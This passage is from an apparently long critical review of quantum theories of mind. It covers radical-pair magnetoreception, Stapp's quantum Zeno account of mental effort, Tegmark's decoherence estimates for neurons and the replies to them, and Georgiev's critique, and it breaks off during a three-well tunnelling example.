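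The proposed sensor is a radical pair, two molecules that each have an unpaired electron. Each electron has a property called spin, which makes it behave like a tiny magnet, and the two spins can combine in a singlet state or a triplet state. *What Computational Simulations Tell Us about Cryptochromes in Magnetoreception* explains that the amounts of chemical products depend on how the pair switches between these states. A magnetic field can influence the switching, so the amounts of these products could in principle indicate the field's direction.

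The molecules in the pair that Denton and colleagues studied are only about 0.45 nanometres apart. At that distance, the magnetic interaction between the electrons is about 1,000 times stronger than the effect of the Earth's field, and earlier models implied that it would block any response to the field. In the simulations, the pair starts in the triplet state, and the two molecules can bond only if it becomes a singlet. Denton and colleagues found that the pair could respond to the Earth's field if this bonding was much faster than the escape of one of the molecules, which also ends the pair. Because a pair that becomes a singlet then bonds almost immediately, the reaction acts as a continual test of whether the pair is still a triplet, and this slows the change from triplet to singlet. The slowing also gives some of the pair's states the same energy. Whether a weak magnetic field can then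 connect those states to the reaction depends on the field's direction.

In a simple model with one atomic nucleus, turning the field changed the relative yield of the bonding reaction by up to 48%, and adding random variation in the distance between the molecules raised this to 58%. The effect was much smaller in more realistic models. When Denton and colleagues took the molecules' positions from two simulations of the protein's motion, the largest change was about 8% in one and 1.2% in the other. With five nuclei it fell below 1%. Random magnetic disturbances could reduce it further. But 1% would still be large compared with the roughly 0.01% that models predict for the better-accepted radical pair in cryptochrome.

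Denton and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct experimental evidence yet that this pair responds to fields as weak as the Earth's, and they describe their work as a first exploration of whether the mechanism is feasible. They mention that other researchers have invoked the same pair to explain magnetic effects on the growth of new neurons, but their own simulations include no neurons, nerve impulses or synapses. The simulated quantum state belongs to a few electron and nuclear spins inside one protein and has to survive disturbance for only about 700 nanoseconds, which is very different from holding a pattern of activity in place across many neurons.

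If experiments confirmed the mechanism in birds, they would show that a Zeno effect can influence an animal's behaviour, but not that the animal's mind can use one. The speed of a chemical reaction would determine how strongly the effect held the spins in place, regardless of what the bird was attending to.

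## Attention as repeated measurement

In Stapp's theory, a person's mental effort sets the rate of measurement in the brain. In *On the Work of Henry P. Stapp*, Donald finds this mechanism in Stapp's papers from 1999 onwards. According to Donald, the earlier papers seem to suggest that the structure of the brain's physical state directs the collapse.

### From many alternatives to one act

*Quantum physics in neuroscience and psychology* (Schwartz, Stapp and Beauregard, 2005) describes the theory in terms of three processes. Suppose someone is deciding whether to reach for a cup.

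Process 2 is the brain's undisturbed evolution under the Schrödinger equation. As small uncertainties at the synapses grow, the brain's state comes to include many alternatives. Some contain the template for action that would move the arm towards the cup, and others contain templates for other actions.

Process 1 poses a yes-or-no question to the brain, such as whether the template for reaching is present. Its effect on the brain's density matrix S is

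S → PSP + (I − P)S(I − P)

The projection operator P keeps only the part of the state that corresponds to "yes", and I − P keeps the rest. If the question is whether the particle in the box is on the left, PSP is the 0.75 in the table and (I − P)S(I − P) is the 0.25. The formula leaves out the two off-diagonal entries of 0.433, so Process 1 turns the first of the box's two tables into the second without choosing between left and right.

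Process 3, which Stapp describes as nature's choice, selects the answer according to the Born rule. The person chooses only the question, so a single question gives them little control over the result. In *Quantum Interactive Dualism* (2006), Stapp concedes that the randomness of the answers tends to cancel any effect of the person's intention.

His remedy is to repeat the question. After a yes, the template is present, but Process 2 would soon change it. If effort makes the person ask the same question in quick succession, the quantum Zeno effect keeps the answer at yes, and the template lasts long enough to move the arm.

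Suppose that the first answer has a 25% chance of being yes, and that the act needs the template to last for half a second. Without further questions, the template would change completely in that time, as the particle does when it crosses the box. With ten questions during the half-second, the template has a 78% chance of surviving, so the person has a 19.5% chance of reaching for the cup. With 100 questions, the chance of reaching for the cup is 24.4%. More effort can bring this chance closer to 25% but not above it, because effort doesn't change the probability of the first yes.

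The Zeno effect preserves a "no" answer just as well as a "yes". In the 1990 experiment, beryllium ions that started in level 2 also tended to stay there. A person who got a "no" and then rapidly repeated the question would keep the template from appearing. Effort must therefore speed up the questions only after a "yes". Stapp can allow for this because, on his account, each answer is also an experience, so the person knows which one occurred.

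Stapp presents the theory as orthodox quantum mechanics, but several parts of it are his own.

| Step | Standard quantum theory | Stapp's addition |
|---|---|---|
| Process 2 | The state evolves by the Schrödinger equation | Rival templates for action build up in the brain's state |
| Process 1 | A measurement removes the off-diagonal terms | A conscious intention is a measurement on the person's own brain, and "yes" means that the template is present |
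| Process 3 | The Born rule gives the odds of each answer | None in this version of the theory |
| Repetition | Frequent measurement can slow change | Mental effort raises the rate of measurement |

The model depends mainly on the link between effort and the rate of measurement. Stapp calls it "consistent and plausible" to add this rule to von Neumann's rules, a modest claim because many other rules would also be consistent with them. In *Philosophy of Mind and the Problem of Free Will*, Stapp (2008) states that the mind influences only the timing of the questions in his model. The brain learns by trial and error which template goes with which intention. In *A Model of the Quantum-Classical and Mind-Brain Connections*, Stapp (2008) also supposes that the brain makes available at each moment the question most likely to get a yes.

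The mind's only contribution is therefore the number of questions per second, which Schwartz and colleagues call "attention density". They point out that the psychologist William James described the will similarly in 1892, as the effort of holding a difficult idea before the mind. Limiting the mind to this one quantity makes the theory more definite than Beck and Eccles's, but it leaves the mind a small part in deliberation, because the brain produces the plan for an act and effort can only make that plan last longer.

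### The calcium ion as a source of alternatives

The brain's state must contain rival templates for Process 1 to select from. Schwartz and colleagues trace these to the channels that let calcium into the nerve terminal. A channel is less than a nanometre wide at its narrowest point, which confines a calcium ion sideways, so the uncertainty principle makes the ion's sideways velocity uncertain. The ion's wave packet, the region where a measurement might find it, then spreads out on the way to the vesicle. The ion may hit or miss the site that triggers release, and both possibilities remain in the brain's state. *Quantum Ontologies and Mind-Matter Synthesis* claims that every release is superposed with a non-release of comparable weight.

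A calcium ion has a mass of 6.6 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms. With a position uncertainty of 1 nm, the same formula that Eccles applied to the vesicle gives

Δv ≈ ħ/(m Δx) ≈ 1.6 metres per second

In *On Quantum Theories of the Mind*, Stapp puts the quantum uncertainty in the ion's velocity at about 1.5 metres per second. The ion's typical thermal speed in any one direction at body temperature is about 250 metres per second, about 160 times greater. Stapp puts the ratio of the uncertainty to the thermal velocity at about 4 × 10⁻³, and *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* puts the thermal velocity at about 300 times the uncertainty. Both ratios fit the ion's total thermal speed in three dimensions, about 440 metres per second.

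Stapp then supposes that the ion travels 50 nm to the trigger site. Multiplying this distance by his ratio gives a spread of 0.2 nm, which is about the size of the ion and, by his estimate, the site. He concludes that quantum uncertainty strongly affects whether the ion hits its target.

This calculation assumes that the ion flies straight to the site. But the ion is surrounded by water, and collisions randomise its direction after about a thousandth of a nanometre, so it reaches the site by diffusion, or random wandering. If free calcium diffuses through cytoplasm, the fluid inside the cell, at about 220 square micrometres per second, a typical ion takes about 2 microseconds to get 50 nm from the channel. By then, diffusion has spread its possible positions by about 29 nm in each direction, roughly 150 times Stapp's 0.2 nm. Because independent spreads add as squares, the quantum contribution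 would account for only about one part in 20,000 of the variance. Even this figure overstates the quantum contribution, because collisions erase the ion's initial velocity almost at once.

*Constraints on Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2009) adapts the argument, starting with a wave packet 10 nm wide and letting it spread for a tenth of a millisecond. Free spreading would carry the ion about 16 micrometres, farther than the width of a typical synapse. But assuming free motion greatly exaggerates how far the ion can get, because an ion moving freely at its thermal speed would travel 2.5 centimetres in that time, whereas in reality it diffuses only about 0.2 micrometres along any one line.

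A better argument for Stapp is that the water molecules also obey quantum mechanics, and the exact result of each collision is uncertain. If no collapse has occurred, the combined state of the ion and the water should include many different paths, whatever the width of the channel. Schwartz and colleagues need only some large quantum effect in the brain, and they chose calcium because the relevant sizes are known. But the probabilities of these paths are those of ordinary diffusion, so they are no evidence that quantum theory is needed to predict when release occurs. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* acknowledges that one might then see no way to distinguish a quantum model of the brain from a classical statistical one. In Stapp's theory, the difference has to come from Process 1.

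One of Smith's two objections to the calcium argument is that the channel widens at its base to considerably more than 2 nm, whereas Stapp assumed a width of 1 nm. But the narrowest part does most to confine the ion, so this objection isn't decisive. Smith reports that the narrowest part of a related potassium channel is about 0.3 nm across. Confinement to 0.3 nm would raise the velocity uncertainty to 5.3 metres per second, and confinement to 2 nm would lower it to 0.8. Both are small compared with 250 metres per second.

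Smith also objects that release needs several ions acting together. *The Eccles-Beck Approach* allows for this, as it assumes that release occurs when a specified number of ions reach the trigger site. The need for several ions doesn't eliminate the uncertainty about release, but it makes a tiny shift in one ion's path less important, because the shift changes the result only when the other ions leave the count just short of that number.

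### A brain rhythm as the template

In *A Model of the Quantum-Classical and Mind-Brain Connections*, Stapp replaces the general idea of a template with a system described by equations. He cites evidence that conscious experience is accompanied by electrical oscillations at about 40 hertz (cycles per second) that are synchronized across widely separated parts of the brain. In the model, the held state is one such oscillation.

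An oscillator suits his purpose because its classical and quantum descriptions are almost the same. A classical oscillator, such as a pendulum with a small swing, traces a circle on a graph of its position against its momentum, in suitable units. In quantum theory, a coherent state is a small blurred disc that travels round the same circle without spreading. The disc is about one unit wide, and the radius of the circle is √(2m), where m is the oscillator's energy in quanta.

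At 40 hertz, one quantum is 2.65 × 10⁻³² joules. The thermal energy k_BT equals about 1.6 × 10¹¹ of these quanta, which gives a radius of about 570,000 units. Stapp's two 2008 papers give radii of about one million and ten million units, and the smaller figure is much closer.

The model contains two weakly connected oscillators. One represents the template, and the other represents its surroundings. If the template starts with all the energy and a swing of size C, the two swings after a time t are

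template: C cos(gt)
surroundings: C sin(gt)

where g measures the strength of the connection. Left alone, the template loses all its energy to the surroundings by the time t = π/(2g), and later gets it back.

Stapp supposes that the person repeatedly asks whether the template is where it would be if it had lost no energy. The question changes from moment to moment because the expected position travels round the circle 40 times a second. If the answer is yes each time, the template stays on its expected course, even though it would otherwise lose energy to its surroundings. He argues that the questions need to be frequent only relative to the rate of this energy loss, which can be much slower than a single cycle.

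### How fast the questions must come

Neither 2008 paper gives a number of questions per second. The estimates here use Stapp's model but are not his. They give the rate at which a person must repeat the question to hold the template for 0.1 seconds with a 10% chance of losing it.

The most demanding question is whether the oscillation is in one fixed coherent state. The energy of a coherent state is spread by ħω√m, where ω = 2π × 40 = 251 per second. Putting this into the general formula for the Zeno effect gives, for n questions during a time T,

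chance of loss ≈ m(ωT)²/n

With m = 1.6 × 10¹¹ and T = 0.1 seconds, limiting the loss to 10% requires about 10¹⁵ questions, or one every 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. Light travels 30 nm in that time, less than the width of a vesicle.

However, Stapp's questions move with the 40-hertz oscillation, so they only have to counter its loss of energy to the surroundings, not stop the oscillation itself. If that loss would be complete after 0.1 seconds, g is about 16 per second, and replacing ω with g in the formula lengthens the interval about 250 times, to roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. The result is similar whether the surroundings start at rest or are already oscillating as strongly as the template. The required frequency of questions rises in proportion to the template's energy.

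*Philosophy of Mind and the Problem of Free Will* uses exact coherent states of this kind. In *A Model of the Quantum-Classical and Mind-Brain Connections*, Stapp says that such a measurement would need "fantastic precision", and he uses a coarser question instead. It asks whether the template lies anywhere within a moving square whose sides are 1% of the circle's radius. According to his calculation, the total chance of loss is then about

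50(gT)²/n

At the same rate of energy loss, this requires about 1,230 questions in 0.1 seconds, or one every 81 microseconds. A square ten times wider would require a tenth as many.

| Question | Time between questions (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Is the oscillation in one fixed coherent state? | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Is it in a coherent state that moves as expected? | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Is it in a moving square with sides 1% of the radius? | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
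| Is it in a moving square with sides 10% of the radius? | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |

The last two figures depend on a doubtful step in Stapp's calculation. He assumes that each yes resets the system, so that the template fills the whole square again and the surroundings are at rest. But a yes can leave a template well inside the square almost unchanged. The template's disc is one unit wide and the square is thousands of units wide, so a yes doesn't push the template back to the centre or return the energy it has lost.

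Without the fresh starts, the template drifts as it would if no questions were asked. In the example, its centre leaves the smaller square after about 6.4 milliseconds, whether the person has asked 80 questions by then or 800. To stop it at the edge, the person would have to ask questions at intervals shorter than the time the disc takes to move its own width, which is about a microsecond at that point. Holding it there reliably for the rest of the 0.1 seconds would require intervals much shorter than that. Coarse questions are easier to ask but do little to hold the template in place.

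Theoretical work on the Zeno effect supports this objection. *Classical Limit of the Quantum Zeno Effect by Environmental Decoherence* (2014) explains that frequent monitoring of a classical system only removes the cases in which the system has left a given region, without preventing it from leaving. *Classical limit of the quantum Zeno effect* (Facchi, Graffi and Ligabò, 2009) concludes that the effect vanishes as quantum theory approaches its classical limit. Stapp compares the brain oscillation to the pendulum of a grandfather clock, which neither thermal noise nor decoherence noticeably disturbs. This comparison is a problem for him because people can watch a pendulum as often as they like without changing its swing.

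Repeated measurement can still restrain an oscillator. *Freezing a Coherent Field Growth in a Cavity by Quantum Zeno Effect* (2008) reports an experiment in which an outside source fed small pulses into an electromagnetic field in a superconducting cavity. The field's energy would normally have grown with the square of the time, but repeated measurements of the number of photons inhibited this growth. Each measurement also randomised the field's phase, its position within the cycle. The experimenters could therefore limit the field's strength but not keep its oscillation predictable, whereas Stapp's template requires distant oscillations to keep in step.

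A different question might avoid this. In *Quantum Zeno dynamics of a field in a cavity*, Raimond, Facchi and colleagues (2012) calculate that frequent interactions with atoms could confine such a field to a chosen set of states while letting it move among them. Their simulations include realistic experimental imperfections. This is closer to what Stapp wants, but they propose probing the field with atoms sent through a specially built cavity.

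The requirement is harder to meet because Stapp's complete template combines oscillations in many brain regions, and a yes outcome requires all of them to be on course. If 1,000 regions each go off course independently, their chances of loss add up, and every interval in the table must be 1,000 times shorter.

Even for a single region and with the fresh starts that Stapp assumes, the smaller square requires about 12,000 questions a second. He says the brain constructs these questions, but a typical cortical neuron can fire only a few hundred times a second. Preparing one question for effort to repeat would not solve this problem, because the expected position moves by 2% of the radius, twice the width of the square, in the 81 microseconds between questions. The brain would have to prepare the whole moving sequence in advance.

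## How fast superpositions decohere in synapses and neurons

In Beck and Eccles's model, the trigger for transmitter release passes through a superposition of two positions. Stapp's theory starts from a superposition of whole patterns of brain activity. Physicists can estimate how long either superposition would last from how quickly its alternatives would leave the surrounding molecules in different states.

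### Estimating a decoherence time

Suppose that an ion in water is in a superposition of two places a distance d apart. Water molecules with a quantum wavelength λ strike it Λ times per second. After a time t, the collisions have multiplied the off-diagonal terms of the ion's density matrix by

f = exp[−Λt(1 − exp(−d²/2λ²))]

The wavelength sets the smallest separation that one collision can resolve. At body temperature it is about 0.03 nm for a water molecule or a sodium ion. A single collision destroys the interference if the two places are at least 0.1 nm apart, but it takes about 200 collisions if they are only 0.003 nm apart.

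When N ions differ between the alternatives, there are N times as many collisions to carry away a record, so for well-separated places the decoherence time is

τ = 1/(NΛ)

Decoherence is usually much faster than friction. A speck a billion times as heavy as a water molecule needs roughly a billion collisions to slow down, because each collision takes only a tiny share of its momentum. But the first collision carries away nearly all the information about where the speck is. Stapp argued in 1991 that the environment probably affects certain neural processes too weakly to matter. The physicist Max Tegmark suspects that such claims overlook the difference between decoherence and friction.

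### Tegmark's calculation for a neuron

Tegmark made the best-known estimate for the brain in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, published in 2000. He considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, sodium ions flow into its axon, the long fibre that carries the impulse, and change the voltage across the membrane from about −0.07 to +0.03 volts. The number of ions needed is

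N = πDLf ε₀ΔU/(qh)

Tegmark took an axon of diameter D = 10 micrometres and length L = 10 centimetres, with a fraction f = 1/1,000 of its surface uninsulated. The voltage change ΔU is 0.1 volts, the membrane's thickness h is 8 nm, q is the charge of one ion and ε₀ is the permittivity of free space. These values give about two million ions, which he rounded to a million. The ions are inside the axon in one state of the superposition and outside it, about 10 nm away, in the other.

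| What registers the ions' positions | Tegmark's decoherence time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Collisions with other ions | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Collisions with water molecules | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Electric forces from nearby ions | 10⁻¹⁹ |

Water molecules outnumber ions by about 5,000 to 1, but ions scatter one another more strongly because they are charged, so the first two times are similar. Tegmark compared these results with the 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds that neural processes typically take. Even 10⁻³ seconds is 10¹⁷ times as long as 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

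The figures are rough. Putting Tegmark's own inputs into his formulas gives values two to seven times as large as those in the table. The last entry has a larger problem because the exponent in f grows with the square of the time in that mechanism. A million ions that each have their own neighbours therefore shorten the decoherence time by a factor of a thousand, not a million. This gives about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, still far below a millisecond. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a sceptical assessment by physicists, calls Tegmark's estimate conservative because it includes only the most important sources of decoherence.

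### From the neuron to the mind

Tegmark uses these numbers to argue that thought is a classical process.

1. Different conscious states correspond to different patterns of firing neurons.
2. A superposition of two such states therefore puts some neurons in a superposition of firing and not firing, with about a million ions per neuron in two places at once.
3. The surroundings destroy that superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.
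4. Quantum mechanics plays a special part in a process only if superpositions last about as long as the process does.
5. So quantum mechanics plays no special part in thought.

He allows one exception. Decoherence leaves some apparent randomness, which a simulated brain could get from a random number generator.

Few neuroscientists would dispute the first premise, but Tegmark concludes too much from it. He argues that even an undiscovered brain system with long-lived coherence couldn't make consciousness quantum, because it would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. A quantum computer also loses its superposition when someone reads the result, yet the result depends on earlier interference. A well-isolated system in the brain could in principle work the same way, but defenders of this idea would have to find the system and show that it is isolated.

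The second premise describes a state that never forms, because a million ions don't cross the membrane together. They enter over roughly a millisecond, about one per nanosecond. By Tegmark's estimate, a superposition involving a single ion lasts about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, which is about 100,000 times shorter than the gap before the next ion crosses. Tegmark notes that such superpositions decohere while they are still forming. The figure of 10⁻²⁰ seconds is therefore not the lifetime of any state in a real neuron, but this helps his argument, since even 10⁻¹⁴ seconds is a hundred billion times shorter than a millisecond.

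*Indispensable Role of Quantum Theory in the Brain Dynamics* objects that the number of ions can't be exactly a million. A superposition of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 ions would also decohere, although nobody would regard the two states as different classical worlds. The paper concludes that decoherence is necessary but not sufficient for classical behaviour. This is right, because decoherence doesn't select one outcome, but Tegmark's argument needs only the loss of interference.

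Another objection, from *Quantum Decoherence Timescales for Ionic Superposition States in Ion Channels* (2014), is that Tegmark assumes the superposed positions are 10 nm apart and ignores the real structure of an ion channel. The separation matters less than it seems to. Reducing it to 1 nm doesn't change the decoherence time for collisions, because both distances are much larger than the wavelength of 0.03 nm, though it makes the decoherence time for electric forces ten times longer.

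A better objection is that a collision rate for open water doesn't apply in the narrowest part of a channel, where an ion is in close contact with protein. The idea of separate collisions comes from gases and doesn't fit open water well either, because an ion in a liquid always has molecules touching it. The single-ion figure could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred billion for a superposition to last a millisecond.

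Such estimates can depend heavily on their assumptions, as a dispute over microtubules shows. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that these protein tubes, which help cells keep their shape, perform quantum computations. Some earlier calculations counted only a speculative effect of quantum gravity and concluded that a superposition in a microtubule could last a second. Tegmark included the electric force from a nearby ion and got 10⁻¹³ seconds. His formula depends on the cube of the distance to that ion, and on how much charge moves and how far. *Quantum Decoherence Timescales for Ionic Superposition States in Ion Channels* cites later estimates, some of which allow for coherent states.

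The estimate also depends on which property differs between the superposed states. The electron spins that Denton and colleagues simulated in cryptochrome only have to stay coherent for about 700 nanoseconds. Coherence for that long is more plausible for spins than for an ion's position, because a passing water molecule is affected far more by a particle's position than by the direction of its spin.

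### Koch and Hepp's objection

In *Quantum mechanics in the brain* (2006), the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp made a broader case against quantum theories of the brain, asking whether neurobiology leaves any scope for quantum computation. Jedlicka (2017) quotes their main argument in *Revisiting the Quantum Brain Hypothesis*. Koch and Hepp accept that brains obey quantum mechanics, but write that they "do not seem to exploit any of its special features". In their view, receptors and channel proteins are so large that physiologists can treat them as classical objects. Synaptic transmission and nerve impulses each involve thousands of ions and transmitter molecules, which interact by diffusion or through a voltage that extends over tens of micrometres. Both processes would destroy coherence, so neurons could exchange only classical information.

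This is a strong argument against a quantum computer made of neurons. It is weaker against Beck and Eccles's proposal, because a light particle can tunnel inside a large molecule, as electrons do in respiratory enzymes.

Jedlicka makes a different reply to Koch and Hepp. Some evidence suggests that networks of neurons operate near a critical point between order and disorder, where a small disturbance occasionally sets off a large burst of activity. In such a network, a quantum fluctuation could change when a neuron fires, and perhaps what a person does. The superposition would not need to last, because the outcome's effects could grow after decoherence. Koch later accepted that nobody can rule this out.

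But a network that amplifies quantum fluctuations also amplifies thermal ones, which are generally larger. Jedlicka acknowledged that there was still no direct evidence of quantum effects in neurons beyond those in ordinary chemistry. *Experimental motivation and empirical consistency in minimal no-collapse quantum mechanics* argues that the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses already make it far more unpredictable than quantum uncertainty alone would.

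### A single tunnelling event

Tegmark's fourth premise fails for Beck and Eccles's proposal. Their model limits quantum processes to about 10⁻¹² seconds, but a tunnelling event can finish within that time and still leave a lasting result. If an intention changed the odds of that event, no superposition would have to persist afterwards.

Decoherence does affect tunnelling while it is under way. If the surroundings repeatedly register which side of the barrier the electron is on, they slow its crossing, just as frequent measurement slowed the particle in the box. When the two sides have equal energy and decoherence is fast, the electron crosses at a rate of about

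k = Ω²/(2Γ)

where Ω is the constant that set the speed of tunnelling in the box, and Γ is the rate at which the off-diagonal terms decay.

If an undisturbed electron would cross in 10⁻¹² seconds and the off-diagonal terms decay in 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, the average crossing time becomes about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds. This is twenty times longer, but still far shorter than the 300 microseconds that calcium stays near the vesicle. The real decay rate for an electron in a membrane protein could be quite different, but an electron can still tunnel under fast decoherence, which replaces the back-and-forth motion of an isolated particle with a steady chance of crossing.

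Entanglement between synapses is harder to defend. If two synapses were in the entangled state in which both release transmitter or neither does, decoherence would remove the interference but leave the correlation. But to create this state, some physical process would have to entangle triggers that may be many micrometres apart before the surroundings decohered any of them. Light travels only 3 micrometres in 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and chemical signals are much slower. With 1,000 triggers in one shared superposition, the decoherence time would fall to about 10⁻¹⁷ seconds.

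Beck and Eccles therefore can't rely on entanglement to coordinate the synapses, so the mind would have to coordinate them directly, contrary to the Born rule.

### Superpositions of whole activity patterns

Stapp's alternatives begin with one calcium ion and grow to include many neurons. For each stage, the table divides the single-ion estimate of 10⁻¹⁴ seconds by the number of particles whose positions differ between the alternatives. Only the single-ion and neuron figures come from Tegmark.

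| Alternatives | Particles in different places | Decoherence time (seconds) | Duration of the process (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calcium ion takes one path or another | 1 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A vesicle releases its transmitter or doesn't | 10⁴ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |
| A neuron fires or doesn't | 10⁶ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻³ |
| Two patterns differ in 1,000 neurons | 10⁹ | 10⁻²³ | 10⁻¹ |

The shortest decoherence times can't be taken literally, because no single collision finishes that quickly. They indicate that the alternatives leave different traces in their surroundings while they are still separating. Even the calcium ion's trip to the trigger site would last about 200 million times longer than the interference between its possible paths. The brain's density matrix can still contain many patterns, each with its own probability, but the interference between them disappears long before a person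 could act on any of them.

Tegmark accepts Stapp's premise that small uncertainties at synapses can lead to different patterns of firing, but the two disagree about what this makes possible. *The Quantum-Classical and Mind-Brain Linkages* (2007) argues that ordinary decoherence would not disrupt the Zeno effect in Stapp's theory.

### Recent claims about quantum effects in neurons

Some recent papers connect neurons with quantum theory through the mathematics of noise. Ghose and Pinotsis (2025), in *The FitzHugh-Nagumo equations and quantum noise*, start from a standard simplified model of a neuron:

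dq/dt = q − q³/3 − w + I
dw/dt = ε(q + a − bw)

Here q is the membrane's voltage, w describes its slower recovery after an impulse, and I is the incoming current. The constants a, b and ε set the neuron's threshold and the speed of its recovery. Ghose and Pinotsis add random noise and use a method developed by the mathematician Edward Nelson to obtain an equation of the same form as Schrödinger's:

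iħ̂ ∂ψ/∂t = −(ħ̂²/2m) ∂²ψ/∂q² + Vψ

In this equation, q is an electrical property of the membrane instead of a particle's position, m is the membrane's inductance (its resistance to changes in current), and V acts as the potential energy. The "neuronal constant" ħ̂ replaces Planck's constant. Ghose and Pinotsis argue that ħ̂ is probably large and that "quantum-like" effects therefore matter in neurons. But ħ̂ depends on the inductance and the strength of the noise, so a large value could simply mean that the membrane is noisy. It wouldn't show that a neuron can be in a superposition of firing and not firing.

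The derivation also leaves out the energy that a real membrane loses. Nelson's method assumes motion without friction, and Ghose and Pinotsis put the model's damping into a separate function, which doesn't appear in their final Schrödinger equation. The paper reports no new measurements.

Ghose and Pinotsis (2025) are more cautious in their follow-up, *Testing quantum-like markers in neural dynamics*, where they write that there is no evidence for fundamental quantum effects at the neural level. They call a related link, between a random walk and the Dirac equation for fast-moving electrons, "mathematical and formal, not physical".

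They propose two experiments. In one, researchers would record small voltage oscillations in cultured neurons and test whether their power follows the formula for a quantum oscillator's average energy, with ħ̂ in place of Planck's constant. At 40 hertz, thermal energy is about 10¹¹ times the energy of a real quantum, so a visible departure from classical behaviour would require ħ̂ to be enormously larger than Planck's constant. Such a result would be evidence about noise in the membrane. In the other, researchers would time signals at several points along a single axon to test whether they spread by diffusion or by a random walk with a finite speed, both of which are classical processes.

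*Quantization of nonlinear non-Hamiltonian systems* (2025) goes further than a change of notation. It constructs a quantum version of the same neuron model and simulates it with noise, which produces a train of spikes. The simulation shows what a quantum system built to follow these rules would do, but provides no evidence that a neuron is such a system. *Supersymmetric Neuromorphic FitzHugh--Nagumo model* (2026) starts with an equation for the probabilities of a noisy classical system and derives another Schrödinger-like description from it, for electronics designed to imitate neurons.

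Researchers have also measured quantum effects in biological material. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Fiber Optics in The Brain Enhance Processing* reports superradiance, in which a group of molecules emits light collectively, in networks of the amino acid tryptophan. The researchers used spectroscopy on protein structures of a kind that neurons contain. The article suggests that such structures might carry quantum signals in the brain, but measuring light from proteins doesn't show that the light affects transmitter release or a nerve impulse.

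## Can mental measurement hold a brain state against decoherence?

In *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort*, Stapp (2000) replied to Tegmark's calculation before it appeared in print. He wrote that his theory had always assumed that superpositions of brain states decohere almost at once, and that he had designed it so that decoherence would not weaken the effect of mental effort.

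### Questions put to a mixture

Stapp describes what remains after decoherence as a mixture of nearly classical states, only some of which contain the template for reaching towards a cup. Later in 2000 he wrote a longer reply with the same title as Tegmark's paper, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*. In it, he adds that the Schrödinger equation never picks one of these states, so they all continue to exist until a question is answered.

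If the last answer was yes, every state left in the mixture contains the template. When the person repeats the question after a short time Δt, the chance that each of these states gives a "no" is proportional to (Δt)². The chance for the whole mixture is an average of these chances, so it is also proportional to (Δt)². The quantum Zeno effect therefore works on a mixture as well as on a superposition, and Stapp concludes that it does not come from interference between the alternatives.

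He is right that a mixture can show the effect. But this derivation deals with decoherence that has already happened, and the surroundings keep acting on the brain between questions. This continued action could move the brain from a "yes" state to a "no" state or end the early quadratic period.

*The Quantum-Classical and Mind-Brain Linkages* addresses part of this problem. Each brain region interacts with its own surroundings, which give its quantum state an unpredictable phase (the angle of a complex amplitude, which affects interference but not the amplitude's size). These random phases would destroy interference between activity in different regions. But Stapp's template requires activity in all the regions together, so the probability of a yes is the product of the regions' separate probabilities, which don't depend on the phases. If two regions each have a 99% chance of being on course,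 the probability of a yes is 98%. Stapp makes the same point about his model of 40-hertz oscillations.

This would be a good answer if the surroundings changed only the phases, but warm surroundings also exchange energy with an oscillation at random. If the template exchanges energy with its surroundings over about a tenth of a second, the standard equations for a damped oscillator imply that it leaves any exactly specified coherent state after about 6 × 10⁻¹³ seconds on average. In these equations, the chance of leaving grows in proportion to the time, not its square, so asking more often doesn't reduce it. The answer to a coarser question can stay the same despite small random kicks, but asking that question does little to hold the template in place.

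In *Quantum Leaps in Philosophy of Mind* (2004), the philosopher David Bourget also argues that decoherence doesn't refute Stapp. He wants to draw attention to what he considers the real problems. One of these is that if the will worked through the Zeno effect, weakness of will would be everywhere.

### Georgiev's objection and Stapp's reply

In 2012 Danko Georgiev, who also helped develop the soliton model of transmitter release, published a critique of Stapp's theory called *Mind Efforts, Quantum Zeno Effect and Environmental Decoherence*. According to Rudolph's *Microvita and the Quantum Zeno Effect*, one of its objections was that the mind in Stapp's theory acts on the brain without having a wavefunction or density matrix, which standard quantum mechanics would require.

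Georgiev's other objection used a theorem about entropy, a measure of how mixed a quantum state is. Decoherence raises the entropy of the brain's density matrix, and by this theorem, measurements on the brain alone can't lower it. Decoherence also spreads traces of the brain's state into the surroundings, so a mind that reversed it would also have to act on those surroundings. Georgiev argued that if Stapp's model worked despite decoherence, mental effort could produce paranormal effects on nearby measuring devices.

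Stapp replied in the same journal later that year. Georgiev reports in *Monte Carlo Simulation of Quantum Zeno Effect in the Brain* (2014) that Stapp accepted the proof but made three objections to its use against his theory.

1. Georgiev's example was the polarisation of a photon, which has only two states and is too simple to represent a brain.
2. Georgiev used a version of quantum mechanics without collapse, whereas in Stapp's theory a collapse follows each question.
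3. The mind doesn't need to slow decoherence in order to produce a Zeno effect in the brain.

### An electron in three wells

In a 2014 paper, Georgiev responds with a proof that applies to any number of states and a simulation that includes collapse. In the simulation, an electron can tunnel between three wells in a row, A, B and C. Georgiev places the electron in an ion channel's voltage sensor, the part of the protein that responds to the voltage across a neuron's membrane. When a neuron is very close to its firing threshold, one channel opening or closing can affect whether it fires. Georgiev expects thousands of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the human cortex to be this sensitive every second.

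He assumes that an electron's movement controls the sensor. Physiologists usually attribute the sensor's response to the movement of positively charged amino acids, so the electron is better seen as a toy example. It is still a fair test of the logic of Stapp's theory.

The three wells have equal energy, and the electron starts in A. Left alone, it is certain to be in C after half a cycle and back in A after a full one. With time t in units that make a cycle last 2π, the probabilities are

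A: ¼(cos t + 1)²
B: ½ sin² t
C: ¼(cos t − 1)²

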